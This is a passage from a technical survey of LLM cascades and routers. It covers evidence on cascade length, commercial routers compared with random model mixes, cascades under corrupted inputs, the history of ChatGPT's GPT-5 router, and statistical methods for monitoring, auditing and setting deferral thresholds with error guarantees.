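If the second model fails on a hard input, a third might succeed. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Dylan Bouchard tested whether longer cascades are worth having. A search could build any cascade of up to five models, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, from the pool of eight described earlier. For each of 500 budgets, it picked the affordable cascade that was most accurate on half of the questions, and Bouchard tested that cascade on the other half. The experiment covered five benchmarks and nine deferral scores, with 50 random splits of the questions.

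In the earlier table of scores, two-model cascades beat the best single model within budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average. In 118 of 135 comparisons, allowing three, four or five models did not raise accuracy further. The largest loss from allowing a third model was 2.24 points, about five times the largest gain.

Part of the reason is overfitting. On the questions used for the search, raising the limit on cascade length can never hurt performance, because the search can still choose a short cascade. The search often chose three models, but the advantage did not carry over to new questions. Even when Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget. Also, few questions reached the third model, between 0.07% and 7.5% with the average-entropy score and a limit of three models.

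The gain from adding a second model may partly reflect higher spending. A single model often leaves much of the budget unspent, and two-model cascades using the same score spent an additional 35% to 60% of it. On SimpleQA, the best model, GPT-4o, gets only 38% right and the cheapest gets 4%. The average-entropy score gave a two-model gain of 8.2 points there, but its AUROC for useful deferrals was 0.49, and its average gain over random deferral was only 1.2 points. Deferring questions at random would probably have achieved much of the improvement.

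### Splitting the gain in two

The earlier formula for the gain over random deferral had one AUROC term for each stage, and its derivation shows what happens to hard inputs. Let $\rho$ be an input's rank by confidence, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be 1 if the respective stage is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cascade tries every deferral rate from 0 to 1. It defers an input of rank $\rho$ at every rate above $\rho$, which is a share $1 - \rho$ of all rates. Random deferral would pick the input half the time on average. The difference is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \rho$, and a deferral changes the number of right answers by $U_2 - U_1$, so the average gain is

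$$E\big[(U_2 - U_1)(\tfrac{1}{2} - \rho)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}(U_1, \rho) - \mathrm{Cov}(U_2, \rho)$$

Each covariance equals one term of the earlier formula, so the two largely cancel when confidence mostly reflects a difficulty that both models share.

Bouchard also writes the gain in terms of the inputs on which the stages differ:

$$\Gamma(\text{only first right}) - \Gamma(\text{only second right}), \qquad \Gamma(Y) = \pi_Y(1-\pi_Y)\big(A_Y - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

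Here $\pi_Y$ is the share of inputs of type $Y$, and $A_Y$ is the chance that a random input of that type has higher confidence than a random other input. A good score gives low confidence to the inputs that only the second stage gets right and high confidence to those that only the first stage gets right. Deferring inputs that both stages get wrong adds nothing to the gain, but if they have the lowest confidence, they are deferred before the inputs that would benefit.

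*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) gives the shares for a task in African languages, where a model decides how two sentences relate. Using more computation corrected 24.7% of the answers, spoiled 11.2% and did not change whether the other 64.1% were right. With these shares, the formula gives a perfect ranking a gain of 14.3 points over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates. A score that ranked both the corrected and the spoiled answers no better than chance would gain nothing, however well it ranked the rest.

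Real scores can come close to this. On TriviaQA, Bouchard's lowest-token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.764 for the first model's answers and 0.640 for the second model's, and deferring by this score gained 3.1 points over random deferral. On the MATH competition problems, the AUROCs were 0.685 and 0.676, and the gain was 0.26 points.

In a longer cascade, the same formula applies at every stage. The second term then refers to the answer the rest of the cascade would give, and the gain is multiplied by the share of inputs that reach the stage.

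### Scores that only measure difficulty

Bouchard used the simulated scores mentioned earlier to test how a better signal would affect longer cascades. At first, each score was based on whether its own model was right, with noise added. A third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the AUROC was 0.9, and hurt on all five when it was 0.5 or 0.6. The real scores for the first model's answers had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.80, well below 0.9.

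Next, Bouchard mixed in the share of the other seven models that got the question wrong, while keeping every AUROC at 0.9. The table shows how many points a third model added.

| Benchmark | Own correctness only | Half weight on shared difficulty | Largest possible weight on shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.81 | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | +1.07 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
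| MATH (competition problems) | +0.44 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | +0.57 | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

As the weight on difficulty rose, the benefit of a third model disappeared, although the scores detected each model's errors as well as before. Two-model cascades also gained less, but they still beat the best single model. Longer cascades have a further problem because every question that reaches the second model had a low score from the first. When the scores share a difficulty signal, the second model also gives these questions similar scores. In simulations with an AUROC of 0.8 over all questions, the largest weight on difficulty reduced the second model's AUROC to between 0.50 and 0.78 on the questions that reached it.

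These results are averages over budgets and come from one pool of models, several of them old by late 2026. A three-model cascade might still do better at a particular budget.

### Commercial routers against a coin toss

Wang, White and colleagues (2026) also compared routers with random choice in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. They tested six routers that companies offer, in 14 settings, on 800 queries from 17 benchmarks. Their baseline sends each query at random to either Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5 at high effort, in proportions that make its average cost equal to the router's. None of the 14 settings beat this baseline. The table shows each router's best setting.

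| Router | Cost per 1,000 queries | Accuracy | Difference from random mix, in points | Link between difficulty and model chosen ($\gamma$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 | +0.15 |
| Nadir, two tiers | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 | +0.12 |
| OpenRouter auto beta, highest tier | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 | −0.03 |
| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 | +0.18 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 | −0.12 |
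| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 | +0.05 |

Only the vLLM router was within the margin of error of the random mix, and the researchers had set it up with their own training data.

The last column measures whether harder queries went to stronger models. The researchers rate a query's difficulty by the share of 26 models that fail it. They take all pairs of queries that differ both in difficulty and in the strength of the model chosen. $\gamma$ is the share of pairs in which the harder query got the stronger model, minus the share in which it got the weaker one. A router that always sent the harder query to the stronger model would score 1, but no setting exceeded 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all queries from a given benchmark to the same model, whatever their difficulty.

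The random mix was hard to beat mainly because its two models were well chosen. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so every mixture was close to Opus 5's accuracy. Orca, in contrast, spread its queries over 96 models. The researchers conclude that when a router loses to the random mix, its list of models is the more likely cause. Some routers could not yet call Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google had released less than two weeks before the test. The researchers compared those routers with a random mix of two GPT-5.6 models instead. Five of the 14 settings were within the margin of error of that mix, and the other nine still did worse.

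### What the usual objective rewards

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak link with difficulty to researchers scoring routers by accuracy for a given cost. To show this, they sorted queries by difficulty and sent one fifth at a time from a cheap model to an expensive one. Sending the fifth between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave accuracy 6.3 points higher than sending the hardest fifth, as the Rasch model predicts. The same held on the other datasets they tried, except RouterBench.

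A router can also improve its score by using the expensive model for queries with short answers, because providers charge by length and harder queries tend to have longer answers. Sending the fifth of queries with the shortest answers to the expensive model cost 1.5% as much as sending the hardest fifth, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower. In five of the 14 commercial settings, routers did favor cheaper models for queries with long answers.

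The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it for the commercial products. A router designed to leave the hardest queries to a cheap model would have a low $\gamma$, but so would a router that cannot identify those queries. The two OpenRouter products also choose the models their users call most often for a type of task, so they are not designed to maximise accuracy for a given cost.

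The researchers also built their own router, which estimates difficulty from the activations of Qwen3.5-27B and sends the harder queries to Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its choices tracked difficulty more closely than those of the commercial routers, with a $\gamma$ of 0.20 to 0.40 on query categories absent from its training data. But it was 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate than the random mix at three budgets. Even a router given the true difficulties was within 0.2 points of the random mix.

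With gpt-oss-20b at low effort as the cheap model, the perfectly informed router did 1.9 to 6.4 points worse than random choice. The hardest queries also had the longest answers, so the router used up its budget on a few expensive calls that often failed.

The first pair also illustrates that the best inputs to defer depend on the models. The researchers call a query hard if at least half of the 26 models fail it, which is true of 26% of the queries. Opus 5 led Gemini 3.7 Flash by 7.2 points on the hard queries, with a margin of error of 7.6, and both models solved nearly all the other queries. If that estimate is right, the hard queries account for nearly all of Opus 5's overall lead. Both models are far above the average of the 26, so queries with a difficulty midway between their abilities are ones that most of the other models fail.

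### Do the models specialise?

The Rasch model has no room for specialists, because a stronger model has a higher chance on every input. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the formula:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(\theta_i - d_j + p_i \cdot f_j)$$

Here $p_i$ is a list of $k$ numbers describing what model $i$ is good at, and $f_j$ describes query $j$ in the same terms. A model that is strong in mathematics would get a bonus on mathematical queries. Setting $k$ to 0 gives the plain Rasch model. The researchers estimated each query's numbers from the other models' results, then predicted the held-out result.

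Raising $k$ from 0 to 8 lowered the average negative log-probability of the results from 0.27 to 0.24, so the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 76% to 79%. This improvement is small, and the test is generous because a real router has only the query, not other models' results on it.

Nearly all of the 26 models are general-purpose, so the test provides little evidence about specialists trained on dogs or contract law. On SPROUT, an older collection with more varied models, choosing a model by the source of the query worked better than choosing by difficulty, which suggests some specialisation. Lu and colleagues also found that the models able to answer the rarest queries were spread across the pool, although lucky guesses may explain part of that.

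For general-purpose models, the study's results support Bouchard's conclusion that short lists of models are enough. Even when input difficulty was known perfectly, the best pair of models was at most 1 point less accurate than the best longer list.

The study also covers only single questions in English, mostly with answers that a program can check. It therefore leaves out the extra cost of switching models in a long conversation, where the new model must process the earlier text again. Each model answered each query only once, and *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that labels from a single attempt can be systematically wrong when success varies between attempts. All the researchers work for a company, Fastino Labs, and were testing other companies' products. However, they report that their own router gains nothing in accuracy, which is some evidence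 against commercial bias.

### Should the hardest inputs go to the stronger model anyway?

The optimal rule leaves an input at the first stage when no model is likely to get it right. Wang and colleagues reject this for the hardest queries because they believe users would want the more capable model to try, and would ask it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. A strong model's failed attempt may also deserve partial credit, which right-or-wrong scoring ignores. They offer this as a judgement, without user data, and treat the resulting change to the scoring as optional.

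The proposed scoring divides queries into a hard and an easy group. A router scores well if it sends many hard queries to the stronger model and keeps accuracy high and cost low on the easy ones. Its accuracy and cost on the hard queries don't count. This measures whether a router recognises difficulty, but it also rewards spending money on queries that no model can answer, and it cannot show that this spending benefits anyone.

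Part of the disagreement goes away if right answers differ in value. Suppose a right answer is worth $v$ and the second stage costs an extra $c$ in the same currency. Deferral then pays when

$$v\,(\eta_2 - \eta_1) > c$$

In the first table of this section, the gain at difficulty 1 is 0.46, so a right answer must be worth just over twice the extra cost to justify handing over. At difficulty 5, it must be worth about 25 times the extra cost. That might be true of a question about a drug interaction but not of a trivia question. An engineer who knows what a right answer is worth can therefore send some very hard inputs to the second stage and still follow the optimal rule.

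Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, brings in users who may give up. In this mathematical model, a provider has a standard model and a slower, more expensive reasoning model, and loses an amount $P$ whenever a user abandons a task. If users leave after one failed answer, using model $i$ costs the provider $c_i + P(1 - p_i)$ on average, where $c_i$ is the cost of a call and $p_i$ the chance of success. The provider should choose the reasoning model when

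$$P > \frac{c_2 - c_1}{p_2 - p_1}$$

Suppose a call costs 1 cent for the cheaper model and 10 cents for the reasoning model. With the chances from the earlier table, the reasoning model is worth using at difficulty 1 if an abandoned task costs the provider more than about 19 cents. At difficulty 5, the threshold is $2.21.

In Mahmood's analysis, users sometimes prefer the quick model to the stronger one because they don't have to wait as long. If a right answer is worth $5 to a user, an extra 0.04 chance of getting one is worth about 20 cents. If avoiding the extra delay is worth more than that, the user would rather use the quick model, even if it fails. Wang and colleagues assume otherwise, but neither they nor Mahmood have data from real users. Mahmood's analysis also treats repeated attempts as independent, which is least realistic for hard inputs. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance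 each would succeed at least once 40% of the time, but a model that lacks a necessary fact will probably fail all ten.

Data on people's preferences would help settle this. *RouteJudge* (2026) criticises router tests for checking whether a router picks the model that is best on a benchmark instead of the one real users would prefer, given their different expectations about quality, cost and speed. Some routers do learn from preferences, such as RouteLLM, which trains on people's choices between a strong and a weak model (*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*). People can prefer one of two wrong answers, so such a router could learn whether they value a stronger model's failed attempts.

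A cascade can also decline to answer. In an ordinary cascade only the last model can abstain, but *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) lets the small models abstain on difficult queries too. The method relies on models tending to struggle with the same queries, so that a query far too hard for the small model is probably too hard for the large one. On average over six benchmarks, cost fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%.

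In the Rasch example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.1 for a deferral and 0.7 for a refusal. The best choice is then to keep an input of difficulty −3, defer one of difficulty 1 and refuse one of difficulty 5. In the experiments, the benefits were greatest for users who cared about cost and did not mind refusals much. For a user who wants an attempt at every question, refusing early only takes away the small chance that the larger model would have been right.

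## What happens when inputs or models change, and how would one notice?

An engineer sets a cascade's threshold using labelled inputs from one period and particular versions of both models. After launch, a camera lens may get dirty, users may start asking about a new subject, or a provider may replace the second-stage model. An unchanged threshold of 0.8 may then no longer separate the inputs that the first stage can handle from those it should defer. The CIFAR-100 experiment with rare classes showed a mild form of this problem.

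### Corrupted images

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, measured how an image cascade performs as image quality worsens. The cascade used a small network first and ResNet-18 second. They trained both on clean CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 photographs, fine-tuned the small network with the Gatekeeper loss, which lowers its confidence in wrong answers, and fixed the threshold at 0.7.

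Of the five values tested for Gatekeeper's weight $\alpha$, the lowest gave the best deferral score on CIFAR-10 (0.861, where 1 is the oracle and 0 is random deferral) but an accuracy of only 58.4%. The later experiments used the highest value, which scored 0.686 with an accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 94.1% for ResNet-18 alone. On CIFAR-100 the cascade reached 74.4% and ResNet-18 77.1%. The paper also reports a tenfold cut in emissions on CIFAR-100, but the cascade still ran ResNet-18 on 79% of the clean images, so compute alone cannot explain a saving of that size.

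The researchers then tested the cascade on copies of the test images damaged at five levels of severity, and on sequences of 30 frames in which the damage built up gradually. The table shows the cascade's accuracy.

| Images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.2% | 74.4% |
| Weather effects, mildest to most severe | 90% to 75% | 68% to 42% |
| Noise, mildest to most severe | 58% to 38% | 46% to 10% |
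| Gradual damage | 80–85% | 51–59% |

On CIFAR-10, the main problem was choosing which images to defer. Under mild noise, ResNet-18 still got 84% of images right and the small network 67%, so deferral could have helped a lot. But noise cut the deferral score from 0.686 to about 0.35. Mitra and colleagues estimate that better deferral would have recovered about 19 points of accuracy. They don't derive this figure, and a cascade accuracy of 58% under the mildest noise is lower than either network's own accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a deferral score above zero. Sending every image to ResNet-18 would have given 84%.

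On CIFAR-100 with severe noise, both networks classified only about 10% of images correctly or fewer. Deferring an image therefore used more compute without improving the answer, and no threshold could have helped. The researchers suggest that the number of classes determines which of the two problems appears. Two datasets and one pair of networks are limited evidence for that, especially since the datasets also differ in training images per class. ResNet-18 had 5,000 per class on CIFAR-10 and only 500 on CIFAR-100.

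Gradual damage to the images caused a failure that is harder to see. The deferral rate fell from 50.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 34–39% on the damaged ones, and from 78.7% to 59–62% on CIFAR-100. The small network's confidence stayed high while its answers got worse, so the cascade sent ResNet-18 fewer of the images that needed it.

The researchers also measured the flip rate, the share of consecutive frames on which the cascade's answer changes. It fell under every kind of gradual damage, by 67% for weather effects on CIFAR-10 and by 9% for noise. An operator watching this cascade would have seen steadier answers and less computation while accuracy fell by 7 to 12 points. Some of that loss would have happened even with perfect deferral, because the images were harder for both networks. Mitra and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold when inputs get worse, but they have not tested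 this.

### The GPT-5 router

Models change as well as inputs. In ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a system of several models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continually trained the router on records of when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and whether answers were correct.

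User behaviour is a weak signal on hard questions. Someone who believes a fluent wrong answer has no reason to switch models, so confident errors rarely show up in switching data. At launch only paying users could choose a model from a menu, so most of that data probably came from them, and their questions may not be typical.

After GPT-5 launched, users posted its mistakes in mathematics and geography. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router had been down for part of a day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He also said that OpenAI was changing the router's decision boundary, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many users also resented losing control over which model answered them. On 12 August OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking",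 and restored an older model, GPT-4o, for all paying users.

The router increased the use of reasoning models. According to Altman's figures, quoted in Willison (2025), the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. These figures count users, so they don't show whether the extra reasoning went to the questions that needed it.

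OpenAI soon gave the router a second use. On 2 September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. It said that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison that the system was switching models for single messages on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

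Within weeks, the router began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, which answers sooner than the reasoning model. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October and reported that it now handled them as well as the reasoning model did.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*, the Chinese edition of the ChatGPT release notes, lists GPT-5.1 in November 2025, GPT-5.2 in December, a new fast model and a new reasoning model within two days of each other in March 2026, and another fast model in May. Each release can change the gap between the fast and reasoning models, and therefore which inputs the router should send to each.

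On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its standard and light settings, because users preferred faster answers. The update also mistakenly shortened the time on the extended setting, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. In a cascade, a fault like this would weaken the second stage even though the model's name and the threshold stayed the same.

### Why OpenAI withdrew it

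On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic model switching for users of its Free and low-cost Go plans. These users then got the fast model unless they selected "Thinking", which OpenAI presented as giving them more choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays other reasons reported by WIRED. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more. The change also ended the forwarding of free users' distressed conversations, which OpenAI justified by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests.

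Paying users kept the feature longer. In March 2026 it became a setting they could turn on or off, and on 14 September 2026 OpenAI retired it for the Plus and Pro plans, except for switches made for safety.

Users now mostly choose how much reasoning ChatGPT does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider with levels from "Instant" to "Extra High", all served by a single model, GPT-6 Sol. This partly fulfils the plan in the GPT-5 system card to merge the models into one. Business subscribers can still let ChatGPT add reasoning automatically. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* mentions an exception for workspaces that use specialised medical routing.

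Wang and colleagues assumed that users want a stronger model to attempt their hardest questions, whereas in Mahmood's analysis users sometimes prefer a quick answer. OpenAI's experience with free users only weakly supports Mahmood's analysis, because the evidence on daily users comes from an unnamed source and the delays may have annoyed people mainly when the router sent an easy question to the slow model. OpenAI's announcements don't include a measure of how often the router chose correctly, so the withdrawal is better evidence about waiting time and cost than about routing accuracy.

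### Testing a cascade before launch

A useful test compares the cascade with simpler systems that an engineer could run for the same money or less. In the worked example from the first section, the cascade used 3,000 units of compute on 1,000 inputs. A random mix sends a share $q$ of the inputs straight to the second stage, at 10 units each, and the rest to the first stage, at 1 unit each. It costs the same as the cascade when

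$$1{,}000\,\big((1-q) \cdot 1 + q \cdot 10\big) = 3{,}000$$

which gives $q = 2/9$, or about 22%.

| System | Compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 1,000 | 85.0% |
| Random mix at equal cost | 3,000 | 86.6% |
| Cascade | 3,000 | 91.0% |
| Second stage alone | 10,000 | 92.0% |

The random mix is slightly better than random deferral, which gave 86.4% in the first section, because it doesn't run the first stage on inputs that go to the second.

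An engineer should repeat the comparison whenever a new model comes out. If a provider released a model that cost 3 units and got 91% right, the cascade would have no advantage over it. The commercial routers did worse than a random mix for much the same reason.

Accuracy should be reported separately for kept and deferred inputs as well as overall, and both models should be run on both groups. In the worked example, the first stage got 95% of the kept inputs right, and the second stage would have got 96.25%. On the deferred inputs, the first stage got 45% right and the second stage got 75%. A large gap between the models on the kept inputs means that the first stage keeps too many, and a small gap on the deferred inputs means that deferral isn't worthwhile.

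Hard inputs need their own row, since in the earlier example a loss of 14 points on the hardest 100 inputs appeared as one point overall. Models outside the cascade should define which inputs are hard. If an engineer defined them by the first stage's low confidence, the cascade would defer every hard input, and the test could not find any that it wrongly kept. The hard set must also be fairly large, because an accuracy of 46% has a margin of error of about 10 points on 100 inputs and about 5 points on 400.

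The test set should also include the changes the engineer expects. Mitra and colleagues used artificially damaged images, and a text system could be tested on recent questions or other languages. They recommend judging accuracy, the stability of predictions and deferral together, because the flip rate alone would have made the cascade look better on damaged images than on undamaged ones.

### Watching the deferral rate

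The deferral rate is the easiest thing to monitor in a live cascade because it needs no labels. If a cascade receives 1,000 inputs a day and usually defers half of them, chance alone moves the daily rate by about 3 points in either direction. A fall from 50.5% to 39%, the smallest drop in the CIFAR-10 sequences, would be obvious within a day. Monitoring the share of queries sent to the reasoning model should likewise have revealed ChatGPT's broken switcher quickly.

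A rise in the deferral rate also matters because it increases compute. In the worked example, going from 20% to 50% would double compute to 6,000 units.

But an engineer can't tell from the rate alone whether the cascade is deferring the right inputs. The rate may fall because the inputs have become easier or because the first stage has become overconfident. It may also stay the same while the first stage's ranking gets worse. Interpreting the rate requires the accuracy on kept and deferred inputs, as the next table illustrates.

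| What has changed | Deferral rate | First stage's accuracy on kept inputs | Second stage's accuracy on deferred inputs | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs are easier | Falls | Steady or higher | Steady | Nothing |
| First stage is overconfident on new inputs | Falls or stays steady | Falls | Steady | Raise the threshold, then retrain the first stage |
| First stage is unsure of inputs it gets right | Rises | Steady | Rises | Lower the threshold |
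| Both models fail on new inputs | Any | Falls | Falls | Retrain both, or pass inputs to people |
| Provider has altered the second stage | Steady | Steady | Changes | Set the threshold again |

Several of these changes can happen at once. One way to separate them is to run the same few hundred labelled inputs through both models every day. Since those inputs never change, a shift in the results means that a model or its settings have changed. If results on the fixed set hold steady while live accuracy falls, the live inputs have changed.

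### Auditing the inputs that the first stage keeps

Users give a cascade's operator little reliable information about the inputs that the first stage answers itself, and the second stage never processes those inputs. The operator therefore has to audit a random sample of them by having a person find the right answers.

Suppose the person checks 300 kept inputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

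$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If an audit of 300 inputs finds no errors, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce a clean audit less than 5% of the time. For a clean audit of $n$ inputs, the 95% upper bound is approximately $3/n$. Finding errors raises the bound. With 15 errors in 300 inputs, the measured rate is 5% and the 95% upper bound is 7.6%.

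Repeated audits can also trigger an alarm when the error rate rises. If the usual rate is 1%, a weekly audit of 300 inputs finds three errors on average. An alarm set at eight or more errors would then go off by mistake in about 1% of weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, the alarm would have about a 98% chance of going off in the first week.

The second stage can do part of this work. In the worked example, sending it a random 2% of the inputs the first stage kept would add 160 units of compute, or about 5%. Deferral changes the result only where the two models disagree, so a person needs to check only those inputs.

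For example, suppose the models disagree on 30 of 1,000 audited inputs that the first stage kept. A person finds that the second stage was right on 15 of them, the first stage on 5, and neither on 10. The second stage would be an estimated 1 percentage point more accurate on the kept inputs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.9 points. Since the first stage keeps 80% of all inputs, the estimated accuracy loss for the whole system is 0.8 points.

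This cheaper audit misses errors that both models make, which were common in the rating experiments. To measure how often the system is wrong, rather than how much the cascade loses, people still need to check a random sample that includes cases where the models agree.

A random sample also contains few inputs from small groups. In the hardest-100 example, only 40 of the 800 kept inputs were hard, so a sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them. Finding no errors in those 15 would show only that the group's error rate is probably below 18%. An operator can sample more heavily from groups that are likely to be hard, such as an under-represented language or inputs just above the threshold, and then weight each group's error rate by its true share of the kept inputs. For example, if one group makes up 5% of the kept inputs and has a 30% error rate, and the rest have a 1% error rate, the overall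 rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2.5%.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The same arithmetic can help to choose the initial threshold. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv published a method for a trained classifier that gives no answer when its confidence is low. The engineer sets a maximum error rate for the answers it does give, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance $\delta$ that the true error rate exceeds this maximum. The method then searches for a suitable threshold using labelled inputs that the classifier did not train on.

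At each step the method tries a threshold, counts the kept inputs $k$ and the errors $e$ among them, and solves the following equation for $b$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{k}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{k-j} = \delta'$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $e$ errors or fewer if the true error rate is $b$. If the audit finds no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^k = \delta'$. If $b$ is below the target, the search moves to a more permissive threshold; otherwise it moves to a stricter one.

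An engineer who tries many thresholds may find one that looks safe by luck. To allow for this, the method divides $\delta$ by the number of steps in the search to get $\delta'$. The number of steps is the base-2 logarithm of the number of labelled inputs, rounded up. With 1,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, there are ten steps, so $\delta'$ is 0.005. The first row of the table uses the threshold from the worked example, and the second uses an invented stricter one.

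| Threshold | Kept inputs | Errors | Measured error rate | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Stricter | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 4.6% |

Only the stricter threshold meets a 5% target, although the original has a measured rate of exactly 5%. With the guarantee, the cascade defers 400 more inputs per 1,000. More labelled data would tighten the bounds and reduce these extra deferrals. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of 2%, with 99.9% probability, while answering almost 60% of the test images. They counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the classifier's five most probable.

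Conformal methods use the ranks of inputs instead of the binomial formula. One version, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2022, can limit how often a cascade makes a confident error. An engineer takes $n$ labelled inputs and counts the confident errors $E$ at each threshold, then picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{E + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 in the numerator covers the case where the next input is also an error. With 999 labelled inputs and a limit $\alpha$ of 4%, the threshold may allow at most 39 confident errors. The chance that the next input is a confident error is then at most 4%.

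This guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's in one way, because it holds on average over many possible sets of labelled inputs, while theirs holds for the chosen threshold with a stated probability. It also limits confident errors as a share of all inputs. In the worked example, 40 errors are 4% of all inputs but 5% of the kept ones. It uses the share of all inputs because the method needs a quantity that never increases as the threshold rises, and the error rate among kept answers can increase, as Jones and colleagues found for some groups.

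### When the guarantee lapses

Both methods assume that future inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones. In the conformal argument, this assumption makes the next input equally likely to take any position when it and the $n$ labelled inputs are ranked by how high the threshold must be to prevent a confident error. If the camera has become noisy since the engineer collected the labels, the next input is more likely to need a high threshold, and the calculation no longer applies.

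A change in the mix of inputs can raise the error rate even if both models perform exactly as before on every kind of input. Suppose 90% of the inputs the first model keeps are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 30%. The overall error rate is 3.9%. If the hard share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 9.7%. A guarantee of at most 5% error on the original mix does not cover the new one, and it never applied to the hard inputs separately.

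Replacing or updating the first-stage model also invalidates the guarantee, because the new model gives different confidence scores. Repeated tuning on the same labelled set invalidates it too, because the bounds account only for the search that the method itself performs.

An engineer who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it by reweighting the labelled inputs. In the example, each hard input would count three times and each easy one 0.78 times, which reproduces the new rate of 9.7%. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that conformal guarantees still hold with such weights if the weights are accurate. Reweighting doesn't help with kinds of input that the labelled set lacks, so a set of clean photographs can't show how the small network will behave on noisy ones.

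Another approach, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced for conformal prediction in 2021, adjusts the threshold as results come in. A cascade with a target error rate of 5% could raise its threshold by 0.0095 after each audited error and lower it by 0.0005 after each correct audited answer. These changes cancel out when 5% of audited answers are wrong. If the error rate suddenly rose to 30%, the threshold would rise by an average of 0.0025 per audited input, so moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 would take about 40 audits.

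This rule makes no assumption about the inputs. The threshold can't go much above 1, because the first stage would then keep no inputs and there would be nothing to audit. This limits how far the average error rate can exceed the target. After 10,000 audits, the average among the audited inputs can't exceed about 6%, however the inputs have changed. But 10,000 human checks are expensive, and the average can stay low even if the error rate is high for a week. The rule also controls only the first stage's errors. On the noisiest CIFAR-100 images, it would raise the threshold until the cascade deferred nearly everything to a network that gets about nine in ten wrong.
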